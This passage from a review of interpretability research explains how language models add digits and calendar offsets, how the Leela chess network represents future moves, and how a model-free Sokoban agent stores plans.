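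Language models have separate circuits for different digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that distinguish between sums in one column. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the units digit, the answer should be 573. The model gave the predicted answer in 51% of such tests for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the units tests, most of the remaining probability also went to answers with the original hundreds and tens digits.

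These circuits apparently don't pass on carries. When the replacement activations came from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The model must handle the carry somewhere else, perhaps through an estimate of the sum's size like the one in Claude.

### The one-digit look-ahead limit

Carrying is a bigger problem for models that write one digit at a time, because they write the hundreds digit first and it can depend on a carry that starts in the units. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that such models take only the next column into account.

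In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units. A model that ignores the units has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models made most of their first-digit errors on sums like the second one. When the researchers included more numbers in each sum, ambiguous columns became more common and accuracy fell roughly as the proposal predicts. Llama 3 writes three digits at a time, but it showed the same weakness in six-digit sums when a carry had to cross two columns to reach the first group.

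For two numbers, the researchers calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of first digits right, because only one of the 19 possible column totals is ambiguous. But the totals aren't equally common. If the digits are random, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, the ambiguous total, so the figure should be about 95%. Gemma 2 2B (92.2%) and Mistral (94.0%) fall below this, but Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%, which is too high for a model that ignores the units completely.

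An experiment on Gemma 2 9B supports the other half of the proposal, that the model uses the next column. The researchers ran 347 + 231 but replaced the activations of the tens neurons with those from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by almost as much. In this model, unlike in Llama 3 8B, the tens circuit transmits the carry. Gemma doesn't have to write the tens digit yet, so the circuit's main use at that point may be to signal the carry.

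In Wen and colleagues' account, a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity with some noise, which may explain why the one-digit limit isn't strict. For 147 + 255, the lower columns contribute 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 hundreds, barely enough for a carry. For 149 + 259, they contribute 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08. At the noise level Wen and colleagues estimated for Qwen3-4B on a harder task, the model would get the first carry wrong about a third of the time and the second about 5% of the time. With a strict one-digit limit, it would get each wrong about half the time.

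Wen and colleagues also found that pushing Qwen's activations along a "carry" direction changed the digit it wrote, and that borderline cases needed a smaller push. When they rebuilt the digits from probes, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. So the carry seems to be the less reliable part of the calculation.

### Do the rules conflict with the helix?

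Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with the clock algorithm. This appears to contradict the account of partial rules, but Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how a model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues started from the neurons that use that representation.

A neuron that reads a periodic code will seem to follow a remainder rule. Suppose a neuron receives a wave of period 10 that peaks when the result is 158, and it fires only if the wave exceeds 0.9. The wave equals 1 for every result that ends in 8, but only cos 36°, or about 0.81, for results that end in 7 or 9, and it is lower still for other digits. The neuron therefore fires only when the result ends in 8. With a wave of period 2, it would fire only when the result is even.

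Waves explain range rules less neatly. A neuron that responds to a wave of period 100 with its peak at 165 and a threshold of 0.58 fires for results from 150 to 180, but it also fires from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. If a real neuron fires only between 150 and 180, it needs another signal, such as the very long waves found in the fine-tuned GPT-2. Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests would not have shown this clearly, because their sums never exceeded 198. Anthropic's researchers also found important features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, and noted that waves do not describe these features well.

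Unlike a list of rules, the helix explains why remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 should be common in the rules but remainders after division by 7 should not. It also explains how one compact code can provide the inputs to thousands of neurons.

The rules help explain how a model gets from this code to one of a thousand possible answers, and why removing certain neurons damages some calculations more than others. They also cover multiplication and division, where the helix was a poorer substitute for the model's activations.

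Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do not use a coherent algorithm. Descriptions of single neurons cannot establish this. In the small networks that add with the pizza algorithm, each neuron also responds to many inputs and raises the scores of many answers, yet together the neurons approximate an exact formula. The better evidence for a loose collection of rules is that some neurons miss cases that their own rule covers.

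Later work has partly reconciled the accounts. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues inspected the top neurons in their digit circuits and found rules like those Nikankin and colleagues describe. A neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. They suggest that such rules may be fragments of digit circuits, though they call this check small and preliminary. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in Llama 3.1 8B also fall into groups by period.

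It is now fairly clear that these models add through many neurons working in parallel, many of which use periodic information about the numbers. Researchers still disagree about whether to call this an algorithm, and nobody has fully shown how a language model combines two helices into one. The networks that Fu and colleagues trained on single-token sums suggest that different models may also add in different ways.

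## Do months arranged in a circle get added in a circle?

"What month is six months after August?" is an addition problem that wraps around at 12. Small networks trained on such problems place the numbers on circles. Language models also place the months on a circle, so it was natural to expect them to answer the question by moving around that circle.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these circles with an automatic search, described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They broke the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, and grouped similar directions together. Some groups formed rings, with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order.

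Engels and colleagues then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, they replaced Monday's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They concluded that the models use "these exact circles" to solve the problems.

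They did not spell out the calculation, but the clock algorithm from the modular addition networks suggested one. If the 12 months are arranged like the hours on a clock, August is at 8 o'clock, and adding six months moves half a turn to February, at 2 o'clock. In 2026, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* still listed efficient modular addition as a possible use of such circles.

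Two results from 2024 should have raised some doubt about whether models add in a circle. GPT-2 had circles for both weekdays and months but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, about what guessing would give. The two larger models did much better but failed at plain modular sums such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February.

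### Where the month meets the offset

The researchers first had to find where the model combines the starting month with the offset (the number of months to add). They used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that copies the activations for one variable, such as the month or the offset, from another question. They then checked whether the answer changed exactly as it would in the hypothesised algorithm.

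For example, the answer to "one month after July" is August. Copying from "three months after January" should have these effects:

| Variable copied | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Month (January) | February |
| Offset (three) | October |
| Answer (April) | April |

Choosing which part of the activations to copy is hard because a variable may not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with distributed alignment search, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a few chosen directions. Gradient descent adjusts these directions, but not the network's weights, until copying along them gives the predicted answers as often as possible. The score is the share of predictions that are correct on new pairs of questions.

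Feucht and colleagues ran separate searches for months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could copy the starting month, day or hour, as well as the offset, with scores of 93–99%. Just after the MLP, the score for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could copy the answer. This MLP therefore seems to combine the inputs.

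Such scores need some caution because the search trains directions to produce the answers researchers want. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can mislead. A learned direction can combine a component that varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but normally hardly varies. Copying along that direction then activates a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use.

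*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found a more general problem with the training objective that Feucht's team used. The directions learned with it often changed the output more than copying the entire activation did. Changing the objective removed most of this excess, so that part came from the method rather than the network.

Feucht's team also copied entire activations, which involves no training. This method gave the same timing for two of the three variables. The offset reached the last token at layer 15, and the answer appeared there after about layer 18. The method could not isolate the starting month at the last token, so the evidence about it depends on the learned directions.

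The researchers also found the circle of months or days at the token for the starting month or day throughout the network. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs. This is suggestive, but they searched only the five principal components, so they could have missed a small circle.

### Fourteen comes before February

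Copying activations between tasks gives better evidence. The researchers took activations from "six months after August" at layer 18 and copied them into plain sums, along the directions the searches had found for the two tasks' answers. If layer 18 contained February, the model should have named a month or perhaps output 2. It usually output 14, and the copying never made a month more likely.

Counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, the model output the expected total more than 60% of the time across all month questions. Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March and are the same point on a circle of 12. But after copying, the model output 3 in one case and 15 in the other, so it must have computed the total without wrapping around.

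Copying activations in the other direction also worked. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer month questions with "February". For months, copying produced the predicted answer about as often as the model answers equivalent questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40% on all three cyclic tasks.

The worry about trained directions is smaller here because the researchers trained the searches on each task separately, so no search was ever rewarded for turning a month question into the number 14.

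Some interventions copied from questions that the model answers incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", where the total is 30 and the answer should be June. In 63% of these interventions, copying into a sum still recovered the correct total. So in many cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the total into the correct month.

### Where the errors fall

With offsets of up to one full cycle, Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions right. Feucht and colleagues also tested offsets of up to two cycles and sorted the results by the total before wrapping. For months, the first cycle covers totals up to 12, the second 13 to 24, and the third 25 to 36.

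| Total falls in | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

If a model rotates around a circle, "four months after November" should be as easy to compute as "four months after January", because a circle has no beginning or end. A model that adds first needs an extra step when the total exceeds 12.

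This pattern supports the newer account, but not very strongly by itself. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, got 143 of 144 month questions right, including many that ran past December. Those experiments used a different prompt and compared only the scores of valid answers, so errors past December may depend on how the model is tested.

### The same neurons for sums and months

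Language models store numbers partly as positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. If Llama turns August into 8, the total 14 should appear on those circles during a month question. In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the AI company behind the research works through the example one circle at a time:

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
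|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

To test this, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes only on plain sums to read the total's position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the activations at layer 18 formed circles with the same short periods.

The researchers then used the probes to change the model's answers. "Four months after March" adds 4 to 3 for a total of 7, so the answer is July. Moving the activations to the positions for 6 should change it to June. On average, answers moved to the intended month, and the same method worked for weekdays and hours. For weekdays, they used only periods 2, 5 and 10, none of which is a multiple of 7.

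In layer 18 of Llama, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do much of the model's plain addition, working in groups by period. These neurons also add months, weekdays and hours. The researchers chose the 28 because their output vectors lie largely along the directions found for the answers to plain sums. The same test picked out 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

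When the researchers set the 28 neurons to zero, accuracy on months fell from 81% to 37%. When they kept these neurons and set all the others in that layer's MLP to zero, accuracy fell only to 78%. Two of the 28 distinguish odd totals from even ones. Without those two, the model gave more probability to the months next to the correct one, as expected if it could no longer distinguish, for example, a total of 14 from 13 or 15.

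On hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons have one signal that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset. Multiplying the two gives the kind of product that the clock algorithm needs, which the neurons' signals did not show in plain sums. So the model does add months using circles, perhaps with something like the clock algorithm, but they are the circles it uses for decimal numbers rather than a circle of calendar months.

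### Results that fit less well

When the researchers copied a total of 14 into a plain sum, the probability of 114 also rose, and 114 sometimes became the top answer. They suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds when it answers calendar questions, because the totals are always small. This is plausible because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

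The weekday results are more puzzling. Copying from a weekday question into a sum gave totals that were 4 too high, as if Monday were number 5 instead of 1. But the steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday number 2. Feucht and colleagues call this "messy" and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They are still confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, because removing those neurons cut accuracy from 92% to 41%.

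Steering also required the researchers to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, which made the activations unnatural. Even then, steering had little effect on some prompts, such as "three months after January", so the circles at layer 18 cannot fully control the answer. In a footnote, Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete".

The study covers one model and only questions that add time, not ones such as "four months before July". It also doesn't establish how the later layers turn 14 into February. The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B computes an ordinary total is strong, but other models may use another method.

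### What the calendar circle does

The circle shows what the model stores. The 2024 interventions by Engels and colleagues were sound, but they could not show whether the model then rotates around the circle or converts the day to a number. They changed the circle at the token for the starting day, before the calculation. If a model stores Monday there and a researcher replaces it with Thursday, the answer should change with either method.

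Months can also form a circle without any calculation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* found such a circle in simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. Neighbouring months tend to appear together, which is enough to arrange them in a circle. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

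In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle matters again near the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the layer 28 activations along the weekday circle from one day to another, and the model's answer passed smoothly through the days in between. Moving them along a straight line instead made the answer jump between non-adjacent days. The addition is over by layer 28, so this result is compatible with the newer account.

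Even what the circle represents is easy to misread. Engels's team found that "very early on Monday" shifted Monday slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

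Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model to predict an hour, which changed the prediction by about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to store seven separate days that happen to lie in a ring, and to store the time of day elsewhere.

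## Does a chess network look ahead when no search is run?

Researchers who expected Llama to add months by moving around a circle predicted the wrong procedure. Many people expect a chess network to make only quick, intuitive judgements based on familiar patterns, while a separate search program looks ahead.

The view fits the way chess engines work. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and a forecast of the result (the value). The search program plays out possible moves and replies on an internal board and runs the network on the positions it reaches. It returns most often to moves with a high probability or a good forecast, then plays the move it has visited most. Training adjusts the network to bring its policy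 closer to these visit counts, so the network learns to predict in one step what a search would find.

The network also plays well without the search, by choosing its most probable move. A bot that used only Leela's policy earned ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network relies purely on heuristics about the current position or also looks ahead. They thought both were plausible, so this is one of the looser cases of an unanticipated algorithm, as there was no published hypothesis to overturn.

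In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said his team uses "look-ahead" to mean that the network represents specific moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. This definition doesn't require the network to compare several lines of play, as a search does.

### One position per square

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million weights. It has 64 positions, one for each square of the board, whereas a language model has one for each token of text. The input gives the contents of every square, so the network, unlike Othello-GPT, doesn't have to reconstruct the board. The input also marks pieces as "mine" or "theirs", the coding that Othello-GPT had to learn.

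Leela computes the logit of a move from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store future moves in the same way, on the squares those moves involve. If so, changing the activations on the square where a piece will land later should affect which move the network chooses now.

### A knight sacrifice

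In one of their puzzles, it is White's turn, and the only winning move is to put the knight on g6, where it gives check. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. The capture opens the h-file, the column on which Black's king stands, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Without the rook's move, White has simply lost a knight. (Chess players usually count a turn by each side as one move, but researchers in this area count every turn separately, so the rook's move is the third.)

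The team wanted puzzles like this one, in which a plausible guess would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and removed the easy ones, which were those where a much weaker network, with only 390,000 weights, gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning player's moves. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, because when Leela fails a puzzle, researchers don't know which future move to look for. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

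### Patching the square of a future move

Activation patching requires a second input to copy activations from. For each puzzle, the team generated a few hundred boards with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They kept boards on which Leela no longer favoured the original winning move but the weak network's assessment of that move barely changed. Such a change should affect a network that works out the combination but have little effect on simple heuristics. In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the king.

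They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In the example, h6 matters most in the early layers because it is the only square where the inputs differ. In the late layers, g6 matters most because the network reads the knight's move from there. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two turns later.

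The same pattern held across the whole set. The team measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the total probability of all other moves. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

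### From the rook's square to the knight's

If information about the rook's move is on h4, it has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight's move. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that one head in layer 12, L12H12, mattered far more than any other. This head often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first.

An attention head has a separate weight for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Setting only this pair's weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million such weights, so it would be a strange coincidence if this one mattered for a reason unrelated to the future move.

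The team also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If a rook is going to land on h4, the "rook heads" could compute which squares it would attack from there. To test this on puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked information leaving the landing square of the third move, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. They left open the link back to the square the piece came from, so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

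Another probe scored pairs of squares, much as an attention head does, to pick the landing square of the third move given that of the first. It was right 92% of the time on Leela's activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play.

Jenner told Filan that the probe would be hard to interpret without the other experiments. Subtracting the probe's directions from the activations often made the network play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. Researchers had changed Othello-GPT's moves by adding a direction, but the team had no such result for Leela. The causal evidence therefore comes from patching activations and blocking attention weights.

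### Where the evidence is weaker

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and do not describe the full algorithm. They chose unusually complex positions, so they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Even some of these puzzles showed almost no effect. Jenner thought the team could explain many of them after inspection, but told Filan that readers might reasonably remain unconvinced.

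The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved. The effects were much weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. In those puzzles, blocking the special weight in L12H12 had less effect than blocking the head's remaining weights, the reverse of the main result. L12H12 may therefore be specialised for sacrifices rather than carrying information about future moves in general.

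Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captures the piece the player moved first and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more, and when all three land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active in lines that don't.

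### Longer and alternative lines

Cruz also looked for moves further ahead. Probes could still recover the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns counting the current one. Accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, but it was above the accuracy on a network with random weights. Patching the fifth move's square affected the current choice in most types of puzzle, though only slightly in some. The seventh move seems close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

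L12H12 responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they occurred in moves 1–3, 3–5 or 5–7. Reusing one mechanism at different distances takes less capacity than storing a separate rule for each, and we would expect it from a procedure for following a line of play.

To test whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about equally between two first moves. He then patched the landing square of the third move in one line. This often raised the probability of the first move in the other line, as expected if the network compares the two lines. Jenner told Filan about a similar experiment, which his team tried on only a few positions and never published. In positions with two ways to begin a mating attack, blocking one left Leela's forecast of the result high, but blocking both lowered it by more than the two separate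 effects combined.

A newer Leela network gives similar evidence. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Othello researchers) studied it through a substitute model made of simpler features. Anthropic did the same with Claude, but this study replaced the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. The researchers traced a mate with the same two moves, knight to g6 and rook to h4. Features for an attack by the rook were active on h4 before the knight had moved, and a feature in layer 14 passed this information back to g6. This is a single example, but they found the route with a different method from the one used on the older network.

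The researchers also compared the features behind the network's two most probable moves in many positions. The two sets overlapped by an average of 7%. This is consistent with the network calculating several lines of play in parallel, but separate heuristics for separate moves would produce the same result.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the final move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out a move after every layer of the network that Jenner's team had studied by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In a tournament among these partial networks, the rating rose with depth from 351 for the bare input to 1,117 after layer 11, then climbed steeply to 2,268 for the full network.

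In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, while 23,601 puzzles passed the filters for solved ones. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68%, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Leela's own value output rated the position after the correct move as better in 97% of the forgotten puzzles.

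When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, they found similar but somewhat smaller effects, which suggests that the middle layers had found the move by looking ahead rather than by luck. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Setting the same weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

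They also checked whether this link helps to put the correct move on top in the first place. They took forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move was still on top just before the last layer. Cutting the link removed the correct move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest it stayed on top, either because other heads carried the same information or because other computations in the network favoured it.

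In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP layer must have displaced it. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They scored the moves favoured at each layer with hand-written formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, and found that late layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

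Pushing the layer 13 activations away from concern with the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 519 it had missed and miss 129 it had solved, and random pushes helped far less. The push also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. It therefore does more than uncover solutions the network had already found, perhaps because puzzles reward aggressive moves in general. So the evidence that the network finds solutions and then loses them is stronger than the evidence that a preference for safety causes the loss.

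Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training target favoured the safe moves. When they ran the search from training on the forgotten puzzles, it placed an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the network's final choice is a mistake by the standard of its own training. A preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, and sacrifices that win by force are rare exceptions.

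The newer network studied by Lin and colleagues made a similar mistake. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network assigned that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off an internal feature that marks this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues call the problem "defensive fixation".

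These failures make it risky to infer a mechanism from behaviour. Someone who saw only the network's moves would conclude that it can't look ahead in the forgotten puzzles, although the experiments found look-ahead in many of them. A correct move is also weak evidence of look-ahead, because heuristics can produce it without any knowledge of why it wins. Even success rates across many puzzles are ambiguous. Without search, the newer Leela network solved 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five (counting only the winning side's moves). Limited look-ahead would produce this decline, but so would a memory for patterns, since longer patterns are rarer and have more details to store.

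### Look-ahead or stored patterns?

All the experimental results so far could occur even if the network does not calculate ahead. It may instead have learned a pattern such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 if the pawn must capture, the king is on the h-file and a rook can reach h4". Patching h4 would disrupt this pattern because h4 is part of it. An attention head would have to bring information from h4 to g6 to check the pattern, and a probe could learn that h4 is associated with g6. Cruz concedes that his experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

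Using a weak network to choose the puzzles rules out patterns simple enough for a network with 390,000 weights, but Leela has about 280 times as many weights and can store far more patterns. The heads that follow the movement of pieces are better evidence for a general procedure, because they apply to any square and the network uses them to work out what a piece would do after a future move. The mechanism that Cruz found at several distances also suggests a general procedure. However, the differences between sacrifices and other moves, and between mates and other wins, suggest a collection of specialised mechanisms.

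Maia-3, a chess transformer that also has one position per square, gives some further support to the sceptic. It was trained to imitate human players of a chosen rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500 and found that the attention heads that mattered for a move then lay in deeper layers on average. If looking further ahead required deeper layers, this shift should be larger for longer mates. Relative to the shift for the best other move in the same position, it was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. The kind of tactic mattered more, with a shift of 0.51 layers for a knight that attacks king and queen at once. But Maia-3 was not trained to match a search, and Litman did not test for representations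 of future moves.

Unfamiliar positions should separate the two explanations better, because a general procedure should still work where stored patterns would often fail. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-weight transformer to imitate Stockfish's moves without search. They removed from its training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

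| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with the excluded material | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Artificial boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The small drop on the second row shows that the network's skill doesn't depend on having seen the same set of pieces before. But a familiar mating pattern can occur on a board with an extra queen, so stored patterns could still explain much of this result. On the artificial boards, the network mostly followed the rules but almost never found Stockfish's move. It also did worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces; against the same five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Its knowledge of the rules therefore generalizes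 much better than its ability to choose good moves. Mészáros and colleagues studied only this network's moves, so their results don't show whether it represents future moves as Leela does.

Leela looks ahead in the modest sense that Jenner gave the term. In many tactical positions, the network represents a particular later move and uses it to choose the current one. A stored pattern that worked through such a representation would also fit this definition, so it doesn't rule out the sceptic's explanation. "Search" is a stronger claim because it implies a general way of generating and comparing lines. The experiments with two alternative lines offer some support for search, but nobody has yet described such a procedure inside Leela.

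## How does a network trained without a planner plan in Sokoban?

The best-studied network that plays Sokoban makes plans, although, unlike Leela, it had no search to imitate during training. Researchers have worked out much of how it builds these plans.

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of floor and wall squares. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. Other mistakes are harder to notice, such as pushing a box onto the nearest target when this blocks the only path to another. Greedy play therefore often fails, which is why researchers use the game to study planning. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and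 8 × 8 squares inside the outer wall.

### Training without a model or a search

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and receives rewards, and training makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected. A typical reward scheme for Sokoban gives 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, and −0.1 for every step. A *model-based* agent also has a model that predicts what each action would do in the game and a planning algorithm that uses the model to try out sequences of actions, while a *model-free* agent has neither.

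In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a model-free network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 channels, which are maps of the board with one number per square. A layer updates each square by combining its numbers with those of the eight squares around it, using the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move.

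DRC solved 99% of new levels, while three networks whose designs mirrored planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84%. Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist" approach and looked for three signs of planning in how DRC plays. It coped with unfamiliar levels, including some with seven boxes, where its success rate fell by only 3.5%. It learned well from as few as 10,000 levels. It also benefited from extra time, solving about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it wait up to ten steps before its first move.

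Guez and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an approximate form of planning, but they did not look for a plan inside it. A complicated set of heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

### Finding the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that if DRC had a plan, it would store it square by square. They trained one linear probe to predict whether the agent will later step onto a given square, and from which direction, and another to predict whether the agent will push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and it was far more accurate than a probe that received the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

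The network plans many steps ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on their own copy of DRC. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The plan also forms gradually. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 more passes through its layers. During the wait, the probes became steadily more accurate at predicting what the agent would eventually do, so the stored plan was moving closer to the final one. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues used the same kind of probe to compare two newer Sokoban networks. The two-layer network started with a less complete plan than the four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves, and the two played almost equally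 well.

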